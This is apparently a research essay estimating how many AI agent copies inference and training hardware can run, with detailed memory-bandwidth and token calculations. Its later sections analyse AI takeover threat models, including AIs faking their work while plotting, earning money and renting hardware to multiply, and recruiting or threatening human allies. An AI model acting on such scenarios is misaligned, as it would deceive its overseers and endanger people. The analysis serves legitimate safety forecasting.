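Tokens per working day is the most uncertain of these assumptions, and there are now measurements of it. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, published logs of 43 developers using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents spent 2,783 hours responding to requests, including the time their tools were running. Scaled to eight hours by the author, the totals are:

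output = 186.9 million ÷ 2,783 × 8 ≈ 540,000 tokens

new input = 2.34 billion ÷ 2,783 × 8 ≈ 6.7 million tokens

cached input = 52.56 billion ÷ 2,783 × 8 ≈ 151 million tokens

The output is about twice Epoch's figure for human thinking and a fifth of Li's assumption. It is also close to the 499,000 tokens that agents wrote in eight-hour runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks cited in *Compute as People*. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports heavier use by one developer, who used 15.3 billion input tokens and 20.2 million output tokens in 28 days, with 99.3% of the input cached. That is about a million output tokens a day over 20 working days.

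Li treats input as free because most of it is cached. But at API prices, cached input made up 59.5% of the spending that Zhu and colleagues calculated, new input 29.2% and output only 11.2%. Li also assumes that each worker writes too much, which partly cancels the error of leaving out the cost of input. At the average of $14.50 per hour of agent work in these logs, $90 billion a year would pay for about 3.2 million workers on Li's schedule of 160 hours a month.

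The combined number of cached and uncached tokens can fall even when the cost rises. In a benchmark described in *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* (2026), an agent averaged 2.6 million cached and 49,000 uncached input tokens per task. Compressing the agent's history cut total tokens by a fifth but quadrupled the uncached ones. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input would cost about a quarter more after compression.

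### Adding memory to the count

Epoch's hardware-based estimate uses a fixed number of operations per token, which suits short contexts and large batches. With long contexts, the utilization figure has to be lowered to account for the time chips spend reading caches. Epoch acknowledges this problem in the article's notes and suggests modelling memory bandwidth directly.

The GB200 rack running 800 Kimi K2.6 agents with 128,000-token contexts generates 28,000 tokens a second. By Epoch's rule, that uses 0.25% of the rack's 4-bit arithmetic speed, or about 3.5% if we also count the 13 new input tokens for each output token. Both figures are below the utilization Epoch assumed, which was at least 5%.

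The next table bases the estimate on memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. A Blackwell GPU has about 2.3 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents correspond to roughly 2,900 GB200 racks. The author's calculation assumes that all the racks run Kimi K2.6 around the clock at 35 tokens a second per agent, with one token per pass and no allowance for prefill. The last two columns divide the output by 2.7 million tokens per working day, the value implied by Epoch's median, and by the 540,000 measured in the developers' logs.

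| Context per agent | Agents writing at once | Tokens per day | Workers at 2.7 million tokens | Workers at 540,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 12 million | 36 trillion | 13 million | 67 million |
| 128,000 | 2.3 million | 7 trillion | 2.6 million | 13 million |
| 300,000 | 1 million | 3 trillion | 1.1 million | 5.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 million | 0.9 trillion | 0.3 million | 1.7 million |

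Epoch's supply of 19 trillion tokens corresponds to a context of about 47,000 tokens. The median step in the developers' logs had 119,000 tokens of cached context, so the estimate of 7 million digital workers is too high for coding agents if a day's work takes 2.7 million tokens, and too low if it takes 540,000. Speculative decoding could raise the number of workers up to threefold. Kimi has only 32 billion active parameters, so a model as large as Epoch's guess for GPT-5 would support fewer workers. If OpenAI's models had caches as small as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's, arithmetic would be the limit instead of memory, and Epoch's method would be correct.

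Li's figure looks optimistic by the same test. At the rate Artificial Analysis measured, eight H200s would support about 11 agents at 20 to 30 tokens a second each. Li assumes they support 30 agents at 100 tokens a second each, before allowing for quiet periods. Better tuning would have to raise the H200s' output roughly tenfold to close the gap.

### Agents that are waiting

An agent waiting for a tool produces no tokens, but its cache stays in HBM unless the server moves it to slower memory or deletes it and rebuilds it later. In the developers' logs, the models were generating for 41% of the response time, and tools took up most of the rest. Tool calls longer than a minute were 4% of all calls but accounted for 85% of the waiting time.

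For the rack with 800 agents writing, these averages imply about 2,000 agents at work, whose caches would fill about 9 TB of HBM. The earlier estimate of 1,000 was lower because it used the median pause, which doesn't reflect the slow calls. Developers also leave sessions open while they read and think. Counting at most an hour of each such wait, the models were generating only 14.5% of the time. At that rate the rack could serve about 5,500 open sessions, but their caches would need 25 TB, nearly twice the rack's HBM. The number of digital workers on the rack is therefore 800 if we count only agents that are writing, 2,000 if we add those waiting on calls, and 5,500 if we also add those waiting for a developer.

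In *TripleKV*, Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a single H100 running a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The cache for a 50,000-token context takes 4.6 GiB, and the GPU had 32 GiB free, enough for about six such caches. The caches of 20 agents needed 127 GiB. Only four to nine requests ran at once, however many agents the researchers started. Under heavy load, up to half of the agents were waiting for their caches to return from slower memory.

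Keeping every cache in HBM would avoid these delays, but *Continuum* (2025) warns that an unexpectedly long tool call can then block memory that other agents need, and even deadlock the GPU. Moving a cache at every call is also wasteful, because many calls finish before the transfer would. In *Idleness is Relative* (2026), Xia, Xu and colleagues found that agents tend to make short calls in bursts lasting tens of seconds. Their scheduler keeps the busiest agents' caches in HBM, puts the next group's in ordinary DRAM and deletes the rest. Under heavy load, it raised output by an average of 64% over the best alternative they tested.

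Other designs try to reload the cache just before the agent needs it. Jaiswal and colleagues predict when a tool will finish and load the cache from flash into DRAM beforehand. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) proposes that tools report their progress, which cut the 90th-percentile wait for the first token after a tool call by about 21%.

Servers often have to rebuild caches after long pauses. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from the same developers' logs that the cached share of a step's input falls from 96% after pauses of less than a minute to 17% after more than an hour. Zhu and colleagues found that lost caches caused 3.8 times as much prefill as new text did. So only about 1.4 million of the 6.7 million tokens of new input per working day were text the model had not already processed.

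### Workers as a measure of output

Even an exact count of workers would be a poor measure of how much work gets done. Li estimates that a digital employee produces 10 to 100 times as much code and documents as a person, but no more than a person does when it has to click through ordinary desktop software. Depending on the task, the same 6.8 million workers could match anywhere from 6.8 million people or fewer to 680 million. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* recommends thinking of a fast model as a "sped-up worker" with unusual strengths and weaknesses rather than as a sped-up human.

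Tokens are also a poor measure of effort. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software problems, four times each. Token use varied up to 30-fold between runs on the same problem, and the most expensive runs were no more accurate than runs of intermediate cost. Human ratings of difficulty predicted token use only weakly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. If we divide tokens by human thinking speed, a model that rereads files and repeats its edits counts as more workers than one that solves the problem directly.

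A worker's value also depends on its reliability, which a headcount does not measure. Peng and colleagues compared four weeks of a developer's work with Claude Opus and four weeks with GLM, an open model running on the company's own hardware. The amount of code changed was similar, but 74.9% of the commits made with GLM were repairs, compared with 45.9% with Claude. The study covered only one developer and used different agent software in each period, so it cannot isolate the model's effect.

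The strongest reason to distrust the digital worker as a unit is that it implies Meta already had some 350,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's 85,000 employees each used about a million output tokens per day, which is about four digital workers per employee at 240,000 tokens per worker. Forecasts can be just as imprecise. *Jensen Huang just painted the most bold image of AI's future* (Angelo, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive imagines 7.5 million agents alongside 75,000 employees in ten years. That is more agents than Epoch's median for all of OpenAI, but nobody can say how much hardware they would need without knowing their speed, context length and working hours.

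Readers who see only a headline count of digital workers will probably take it as a number of jobs. The cost of a completed and accepted task would be more informative, because it includes retries, waiting and repairs. Worker counts are still useful when the difference being compared is larger than the likely error in the count. For example, Epoch puts the total staff of the leading AI companies at roughly 10,000. The lowest figure in the table above, 300,000 workers, would be 30 times as many, provided that models could do those people's work.

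## The claim that training hardware can run a million copies

Estimates of digital workers are usually based on the chips that companies use to run models, but many scenarios in which AI systems overpower humanity are based on the chips used to train them. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained a human-level AI would already own the hardware to run an enormous number of copies and could start them all at once.

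### Three versions of the calculation

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known version in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Other writers had focused on an AI vastly more intelligent than any person. Karnofsky argued that AIs no more capable than people could still win by outnumbering them. He based his figures on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing power it would take to train and run such an AI. He assumed 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations a second for running one copy:

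10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power that trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky says several hundred million copies would outnumber Google's staff more than a thousandfold and equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Both inputs differ from Cotra's central estimates. The computing power needed to run a copy is a tenth of her figure, and the computing power used for training is ten times what she expected to be available in 2036. Karnofsky says her central estimates would give even more copies, but at a later date.

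Dario Amodei of Anthropic uses a smaller number in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His definition of powerful AI, repeated from an earlier essay, includes the claim that the resources used to train a model can run "millions of instances" of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that this matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Later, he asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere, and concludes that they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to.

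The pseudonymous writer devrandom used real hardware in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024). Meta had trained Llama 3 70B on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. One H100 could produce about 2,000 tokens a second with that model, and devrandom allowed each copy 40:

24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40 = 1.2 million copies

The post assumes that similar ratios will hold for a human-level model.

All these calculations assume that training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it, and that the developer would use its chips to run copies. They also assume that running a model uses the chips about as efficiently as training does, and that each copy could do a person's work with the memory available to it.

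### How large the ratio is

In decode, a model performs about two operations per active weight for each token. Training takes about six, because the software must also work backwards through the network to adjust the weights. If D is the number of training tokens, A the active parameters and s the speed of one copy in tokens per second, then:

training compute = 6 × A × D

compute to run one copy for a second = 2 × A × s

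seconds of running that the training compute would pay for = 3 × D ÷ s

The size of the model cancels out of the ratio because a bigger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. The ratio rises only if the developer also trains the bigger model on more data. One commenter on devrandom's post made the same point and noted that developers usually do use more data for bigger models.

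Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the author's calculation, the compute used for that training could run one copy at 40 tokens a second for about 36,000 years (36,000 copy-years), or 1.2 million copies for 11 days. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports 45 trillion training tokens, which gives about 107,000 copy-years. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copy-years would require 130 quadrillion training tokens at the same speed, about 3,000 times as many as DeepSeek used. Reinforcement learning adds copy-years because the model also trains on its own attempts at tasks, but current models are still far below Karnofsky's figure.

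However, a developer still has its chips after the 11 days. The number of copies that can run at once depends on the size of the cluster, and the amount of training matters only because a large training run needs a large cluster. Devrandom's method, which starts from a count of GPUs, is therefore better for estimating how many copies can keep working.

### Whether the chips would be available

After training a model, a developer usually wants the cluster for the next one. Estimates of how AI companies divide their compute between training and running models vary widely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites one estimate that training took about 40% of AI compute in 2024, and a model from Epoch AI that puts the share at 90%. Epoch AI's count of digital workers relies on an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its compute to run models.

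If a company has about as much hardware for running models as for training them, it could run roughly twice as many copies as the training cluster alone allows. But to use all of that hardware for copies, it would have to turn away its customers and stop its research. A company might do this if the copies earned more than its customers pay, and a government might order it in an emergency. In a takeover scenario, the copies would have to arrange it themselves or plot while serving customers. Karnofsky describes AIs that fake their work in this way.

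### Models that think for longer

In late 2024 and early 2025, reasoning models seemed to weaken the argument for a different reason. OpenAI's o1 and o3 did better the longer they worked on a problem, and a single task on the ARC-AGI puzzle test could cost about $3,000. If the first human-level AI were that expensive to run, its developer could not afford to run a vast number of copies. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) concluded that Karnofsky's threat model had become much less plausible, at least for the first such systems.

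In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) treats the number of copies available on a model's first day as key to policy. If the model needs 100 times as much computing power for each task, it can take on only 1% as many tasks. The first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, which would give researchers and governments time to study them before they spread. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also predicts fewer copies and a higher initial cost.

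The essayist Gwern replied to the first of these posts that developers would use the expensive reasoning to train cheaper models. They can remove the dead ends from the reasoning that solved a problem and train the next model on the rest, so that it reaches the answer with less search. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, as Ord also explains. On this view, a cost of 1,000 times the usual amount is temporary, and a developer has a reason to keep the expensive model private until the cost falls.

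Prices since then support Gwern's view. The median coding request in the AgentX recordings would cost about 10 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, a far stronger model than o3. Longer reasoning also affects the number of copies less directly than Ord's 1% suggests. A copy that generates 100 times as many reasoning tokens is still producing one stream of text, so it needs more time for each task rather than more arithmetic per second. But the reasoning stays in its context and takes up memory.

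### Each copy needs its own cache

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI hardware and the brain, raised the memory problem in the comments on devrandom's post. He argued that memory was already a tighter limit than arithmetic, because each copy has its own KV cache, and that it would become tighter still if human-level AI needed models as large as the brain. In his example of a model with 100 trillion parameters, a million copies would need about 10 million GPUs if each copy's cache were only 1% of the size of the weights.

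Someone asked in a reply whether such a model would also need more GPUs for training, which would leave the ratio unchanged. Cannell answered that training and running use memory differently. Training can process all the tokens of a document together, as prefill does, but a running copy is in decode, so the chips stay busy only if they serve many copies at once. If each copy needs 1 TB of cache and the hardware needs about 1,000 copies to keep its arithmetic units busy, the caches alone would take up about 1,000 TB.

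The effect on devrandom's cluster is easy to calculate. It consists of 3,000 servers with eight H100s each, so 1.2 million copies means 400 per server. The author's calculation assumes 8-bit weights and a 16-bit cache:

memory per server = 8 × 80 GB = 640 GB

room for caches = 640 − 70 = 570 GB

cache per copy = 570 GB ÷ 400 ≈ 1.4 GB

context per copy = 1.4 GB ÷ 327,680 bytes ≈ 4,300 tokens

A copy could therefore keep about 3,200 words in view, including its instructions. That is enough to answer a customer's question, but the median request in the AgentX recordings had 142,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens, each cache takes up 42 GB:

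copies per server = 570 GB ÷ 42 GB ≈ 13

copies on the cluster = 13 × 3,000 ≈ 40,000

At 244,000 tokens, as Singh calculates, one copy's cache would fill an entire H100.

Those 13 copies could only just write at the speed devrandom assumed. An H100 reads all of its memory in about 24 milliseconds, which allows about 42 tokens a second for each copy. Real servers do not reach their full stated bandwidth. At half that bandwidth, a server could run only six such copies at 40 tokens a second, and the cluster could run about 19,000.

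NVIDIA's benchmarks of the same model family show the same decline. The newer ones ran Llama 3.3 70B on H100 and H200 GPUs, and an older one ran Llama 3.1 70B on a server with eight H100s. The last column applies devrandom's formula to these results.

| Input and output tokens | GPU | Output tokens per second, per GPU | Copies on 24,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | H100 | 2,209 | 1.3 million |
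| 8,192 and 1,024 | H100 | 398 | 240,000 |
| 20,000 and 2,000 | H100 | 189 | 110,000 |
| 32,768 and 1,024 | H200 | 120 | 72,000 |

So devrandom's 2,000 tokens a second is realistic for short texts. With about 33,000 tokens of input, output per GPU is a twentieth as high, even on the H200, which has more memory. These figures include the time to process each prompt, which a copy with its history already in memory would mostly avoid. But the benchmarks had no minimum speed per user, so some of these streams may have been slower than 40 tokens a second.

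### What the price of output shows

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubted that the memory problem was so serious. He estimated that in well-optimised systems, generating tokens was only three to ten times less efficient than reading them. He cited API prices as evidence. OpenAI then charged about three times as much for output as for input, and Anthropic five times. If generating tokens were hundreds of times less efficient, he would expect a larger price gap. He also doubted that larger models would change the ratio much.

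Cannell replied that these prices are averages over many requests, most of which need little cache. A general question to a chatbot needs almost none. If every request filled the model's context, the gap would be much wider. In his example, each copy's cache is a tenth of the memory used, so about ten copies run on a chip with enough arithmetic speed for 1,000, and generation reaches 1% of that speed. If prefill reached 30%, output would cost 30 times as much as input. Cannell thought an accurate price would be more like rent on memory, charged for every step.

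Both can be right, because they are considering contexts of different lengths. For Llama 3 70B on an H100, the author calculates that reading a 16-bit cache takes as long as the arithmetic on the weights at about 720 tokens of context. A gap of three to ten times corresponds to average contexts of 2,200 to 7,200 tokens. The 4,300 tokens available to each of devrandom's copies fall within that range, so Greenblatt's evidence supports a million copies of that kind. At 128,000 tokens, reading the cache takes 177 times as long as the arithmetic on the weights. The gap is smaller but still about 50-fold, because an input token at the end of such a context also needs a lot of arithmetic for attention.

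Current prices do not settle the question, because the ratio of output to input prices hardly varies with model size or context length.

### The same cluster with a compressed cache

Llama 3 70B was a normal design for its time. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives a cache size of 327 KB per token for Qwen-2.5 72B, another open model of about the same size, and 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3. Designs since then have cut the cache much further. The table shows how many copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with 128,000 tokens of context, would fit on the 3,000 servers with each of these caches. These counts are hypothetical, because a developer can't simply swap the cache of a finished model.

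| Cache design | Bytes per token | Copies that fit per server | Copies that fit on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 327,680 | 13 | 40,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,000 | 63 | 190,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35,000 | 127 | 380,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 890 | 4,900 | 15 million |

With the smallest cache, the cluster's arithmetic speed limits the number of copies before memory does. At 65% of its stated speed, the cluster could run about 5.5 million copies that only write. Agents also read, and if each one reads 13 new tokens for every token it writes, as in AgentX, the limit falls to about 390,000. Compressing the cache therefore makes devrandom's 1.2 million copies possible if they mostly write, but only about a third of that number if they read as much as today's coding agents.

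A dense 70-billion-parameter model is no longer a sensible choice, however, and V4.1 Flash has far fewer active parameters. The author calculates that, with speculative decoding, a server could run about 1,070 V4.1 Flash agents and the cluster 3.2 million, each with 128,000 tokens of context and the same amount of reading. This is an untested theoretical limit, and communication between chips would lower it. Still, the cluster devrandom described in 2024 might be able to run a million agents with long contexts, using a much better model than the one Meta trained on it.

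Cannell's objection was correct for the models of 2024 and is still correct for any model with a large cache. Whether it applies to the first human-level AI depends on the size of that model's cache, which its developer would have strong commercial reasons to keep small.

### Costs that grow with the square of the working time

Cannell also compared the cost of an agent with a person's wage. He put human thinking at about nine tokens a second, or a million tokens in a working week. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best models for programming at the time, had a context of 128,000 tokens, about four hours of human thought. A request that filled this context and produced 1,000 tokens of useful output cost $1.25 for input and $0.03 for output. A person needs about two minutes to think 1,000 tokens, so at human speed the model cost around $40 an hour, as much as a skilled worker.

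A worker's tenth hour costs about the same as the first. An agent's costs rise because its software sends the whole history again at every step. If each of n steps adds d tokens, the total input is:

d × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. At GPT-4 Turbo's price, the input for 64 steps of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $20, and the input for 128 steps about $81.

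Caching has made this growth much less expensive. At Fable 5.2's rates, the input for the same 128 steps would cost about $2.90, including the fee for storing the text. Part of that total still grows with the square of the number of steps, but it exceeds the cost of the new text only after about 100 steps. Once an agent reaches its context limit and compacts its history, the cost per step stops rising.

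The computation needed to write each token also depends less on context length than it used to. When the context of V4.1 Flash grows from 4,000 to a million tokens, the arithmetic for each output token increases by only a quarter, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Cannell gave the square law as one reason why AI had not yet replaced programmers. The law still holds for agents that reread everything, but it no longer makes them as expensive as people.

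### How many copies a takeover would need

Karnofsky says there would be a civilization-level problem if AIs with human-like skills wanted to disempower people and had a population "in the same ballpark" as humanity's. He counts about 5 billion people of working age. A million copies would be 0.02% of that, so memory is not what keeps devrandom's population from outnumbering humanity. One commenter asked how a few million AIs would outcompete 8 billion people. The replies were that the AIs would be more capable than the average person and better organised, and that most people are busy keeping civilization running.

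The hardware needed to run 300 million copies depends almost entirely on how much cache each copy needs. With Llama's cache and 128,000 tokens each, they would need 12.6 million TB of HBM, about eight times as much as in all the AI chips shipped in 2025. With V4.1 Flash's cache, they would need about 35,000 TB. At the earlier limit of 28,000 such agents per rack, they could run on about 10,700 GB200 racks, less than a quarter of the Blackwell racks that Epoch AI counted. V4.1 Flash is not a human-level worker, and a model that is one might be much larger. But memory alone does not rule out a population as large as Karnofsky had in mind.

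He also treats the first population as only a starting point. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip. The cost of a copy matters more here than the initial number. At $2 an hour per H100, each of devrandom's 400 copies on a server costs 4 cents an hour, and each of the 13 with long contexts costs $1.23. The memory needed for long contexts makes a copy about 30 times as expensive, but a copy that does skilled work could still easily earn more than it costs.

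The supply of chips would soon limit growth. A population that tried to double every few months by renting hardware would bid against every AI company during a shortage of HBM, and rents would rise. Better software would avoid that problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that if developers held capabilities fixed and used a year's growth in inference compute to run more efficient models, they could run 25 times as many instances. At that rate, a population of 40,000 copies that could wait about a year would reach a million despite the memory limit.

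### Whether 40,000 fast copies would do as well

At 40 tokens a second each, 40,000 copies generate 1.6 million tokens a second, and devrandom's 1.2 million copies generate 48 million. To match that total, each of the 40,000 would have to generate 1,200 tokens a second. H100s can't do that with long contexts, but Cerebras's wafers come close. Running 800 agents takes 93 wafers by the earlier calculation for Kimi K2.6, so 40,000 would take about 4,700.

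Whether the smaller group would be as useful depends on the work. If each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof or a difficult debugging session, extra copies help little and speed helps a lot. But if agents pause for tools as long as they do in AgentX, writing 29 times as fast makes each turn only about four times as fast, so 40,000 fast agents would finish as many turns as about 160,000 ordinary ones. Waiting for laboratory experiments or negotiating with people would slow them further.

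Some parts of Karnofsky's scenario, such as recruiting allies or searching thousands of computer systems for security holes, need many copies at once, but many of these jobs don't need long contexts. A cluster could give half its servers to 20,000 copies with 128,000 tokens each and the other half to 600,000 copies with 4,300 tokens each. The copies with long contexts could plan while the rest carry out small, well-defined tasks, which is how agent software with subagents already works.

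Amodei's version of the claim requires the copies to run at ten times human speed, which is about 90 tokens a second by Cannell's estimate of human thinking. By the author's calculation, a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 with 128,000-token contexts can support about 140 agents at nearly that speed, or about 1,000 with speculative decoding. A million agents would need about 7,000 racks, or 1,000 with speculative decoding. Those 1,000 racks contain about 71,000 GPUs, roughly the scale of a large training cluster, so Amodei's lower figure of a million is plausible. His country of 50 million at the same speed would take about 49,000 racks even with speculative decoding, slightly more than all the Blackwell racks Epoch AI counted. Reading new text would also use most of those racks' arithmetic capacity.

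GPUs could not run even one such copy at 100 times human speed. Running a million at that speed on wafers would take about 116,000 wafers, nearly as many as it takes to make the processors for two gigawatts of Rubin chips. Copies can read much faster than they write, so his figure of 100 may be reasonable for absorbing information.

Adding copies also doesn't necessarily make the group more intelligent. Another commenter on devrandom's post doubted that a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 would together be as intelligent as a much later model, and compared them to a human organisation, which can do more work than one person without being much smarter. Identical copies also share the same blind spots, but a developer can teach one copy something and send the change to all the others, which no human organisation can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a given number of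 smarter AIs will often achieve far more than twice that number of older ones. A developer with spare memory may therefore prefer a larger model to more copies, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

Both populations would also depend on people at first, because copies in a data center can't repair a power line or build a chip factory. Asterisk's interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes self-sufficiency as a requirement for AIs that wanted to kill everyone, and predicts that it will come late. It suggests asking how many human workers a given population of AIs would need to keep it running, and how skilled those workers would have to be if the AIs could direct them. Karnofsky argues that AIs could meet these needs by recruiting or threatening human allies and taking control of robots. A million copies could approach more people than 40,000 could, but both populations would need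 the same power stations.

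## AI 2027's forecast of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers

Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies was based only on a count of arithmetic operations. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, uses a smaller number that accounts for memory. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates programming in early 2027, then AI research as a whole, and has superintelligent systems by the end of the year. The AIs matter because they speed up research, not because they outnumber people. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates how many AI researchers such a company could run and how fast they would think.

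### The forecast's inputs

Dean expected the world to have AI chips equal to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, with the leading company using 15 to 20% of them. In the forecast, the company uses 6% of its share to run AI researchers. Dean imagined that by then it would have its own inference chip, with the silicon area of 60 H100s and the arithmetic speed of 100. The chip has 17.8 TB of HBM stacked directly on top and a bandwidth of 720 TB/s. The company uses 4,000 of these chips for AI researchers at the start of 2027 and 10,000 at the end.

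The first model has 10 trillion "dense-equivalent" parameters, meaning it costs as much to run as a dense model of that size. Each copy has an average context of 20,000 tokens. The last column below is Dean's guess at how many times faster the AIs make AI research advance.

| 2027 | Parameters | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 4× |
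| Second quarter | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 10× |
| Third quarter | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 50× |
| Fourth quarter | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 2,000× |

The summary at the top of the same document gives larger numbers, about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second each. That is roughly 670 tokens a second, so together they write about 2.6 times as much as the AIs in the fourth-quarter row.

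The description of the chip also contains an error, because 360 stacks of HBM with 24 GB each add up to 8.6 TB, half the stated capacity. The figure per stack is probably the mistake. Twelve layers of the 4 GB dies expected for HBM4E make a 48 GB stack, and 360 of those would hold 17.3 TB, so the stated total is reasonable.

At Dean's price of $600,000 per chip, the first 4,000 would cost $2.4 billion, or $8,000 for each AI researcher.

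### Trading copies for speed

A company can use the same chips to run many slow copies or a few fast ones. Dean works out both extremes for 1,000 chips. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 5 TB. If every chip holds the whole model, 12.8 TB of memory is left on each. Dean reserves 1.8 TB of that for other purposes and gives 11 TB to caches, enough for 440 copies per chip, or 440,000 in total. Each chip has to read the model and the caches, 16 TB in all, for every step, so it can run 45 steps a second.

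At the other extreme, each group of ten chips shares one set of weights and serves only ten copies. The group reads 5.3 TB per step at a combined 7,200 TB/s, so each copy generates 1,350 tokens a second, but the 1,000 chips then run only 1,000 copies.

Dean's published figures lie between these extremes and don't come with a worked example. The same method reproduces the figure for early 2027 if four chips share each set of weights and serve 300 copies:

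data read per step = 5 TB + 300 × 25 GB = 12.5 TB

step time = 12.5 TB ÷ (4 × 720 TB/s) ≈ 4.3 ms, or 230 tokens per second

With 4,000 chips, there are 1,000 such groups, for a total of 300,000 copies. The table scales this case down to 1,000 chips for comparison. The middle row is from the author, not Dean.

| Chips sharing the weights | Copies on 1,000 chips | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, together |
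|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| 4 | 75,000 | 230 | 17 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million |

The middle option is attractive because each copy runs five times as fast as in the first row, while the chips' total output falls by only about an eighth. Moving to the fastest option cuts the remaining output by more than nine-tenths, because each read of the 5 TB of weights then serves only ten copies.

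These speeds assume that the chips reach their full bandwidth and that links between them cause no delay. The second assumption makes a large difference at the highest speeds, although Dean, who acknowledges it, expects the difference to be small. With the delays that Davies and colleagues assumed, a model with 250 layers would spend about 1.1 milliseconds per step on exchanges between chips, which would cut its speed from 1,350 tokens a second to about 540. The correction Epoch AI fitted to real servers lowers speeds more, because it assumes 30% of stated bandwidth and adds 5 milliseconds per step. With that correction, the 300,000 copies would each write about 51 tokens a second instead of 230.

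### The cache behind the batch of 440

The batch of 440 depends on the size of the cache. Dean gives the model a width of 50,000, which in ordinary attention is also the combined length of each layer's keys. With 250 layers and half a byte per number, the cache for one copy would be:

2 × 250 × 50,000 × 0.5 bytes = 12.5 MB per token

12.5 MB × 20,000 tokens = 250 GB

At 250 GB each, only 44 caches fit in 11 TB. A footnote to the forecast includes a tenfold reduction in memory per copy, which Dean attributes to grouped-query attention. Each copy then needs 25 GB, so 440 fit.

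Tenfold compression is a modest assumption. Llama 3 70B already shared each key and value among eight heads, and later designs compress far more. If the imagined model used latent vectors like DeepSeek's, with 576 numbers per layer at 4 bits, it would store 72 KB per token instead of the 1.25 MB that Dean assumes. The same 25 GB would then hold about 350,000 tokens, although the model would probably need sparse attention to keep the computation manageable at that length.

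The short context is a weaker assumption. Coding agents in the AgentX recordings had a median input of 142,000 tokens, seven times Dean's average. The next table changes only the context length, keeping Dean's cache per token and the 4,000 chips of early 2027. The author's calculation again assumes full bandwidth.

| Context per copy | Cache per copy | Copies at 230 tokens per second | Copies at 45 tokens per second |
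|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 25 GB | 300,000 | 1,760,000 |
| 142,000 | 178 GB | 42,000 | 250,000 |
| 200,000 | 250 GB | 30,000 | 176,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 TB | 6,000 | 35,000 |

If each AI researcher had to keep a large codebase and weeks of results in context, a developer could therefore run only thousands of them at once, rather than hundreds of thousands, unless it adopted one of the newer cache designs. The developer would have good reason to adopt one, and a company capable of automating AI research could presumably reproduce what DeepSeek had published by 2026.

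### The arithmetic the forecast leaves out

Dean counts only memory bandwidth, which Dean considers the most direct measure of performance when a model generates text. For a model with 10 trillion active parameters, arithmetic limits speed almost as much. A batch of 300 copies needs 6 × 10¹⁵ operations per step. Four of the imagined chips could do that in about 3.8 milliseconds at 4-bit precision, if they are twice as fast as at 8-bit and reach their full speed. Reading memory takes slightly longer, 4.3 milliseconds, so Dean's figure still holds. At 8-bit precision, the arithmetic would take 7.5 milliseconds and each copy would write about 133 tokens a second.

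Smaller caches would therefore allow longer contexts but hardly any more copies at the same speed. Even with no cache to read, the 4,000 chips could run only about 350,000 copies at 230 tokens a second.

AI researchers also have to read code, logs and each other's results. If they read 13 new tokens for every token they wrote, like the agents in AgentX, each written token would require 14 times as much arithmetic. 300,000 copies could then write only about 19 tokens a second each. Dean assumes people think at about ten words, or 13 tokens, a second, so the copies would write at about one and a half times human speed instead of 18 times, though they would still read far faster than any person. A mixture of experts with fewer active parameters would greatly ease this limit.

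### What exists in December 2026

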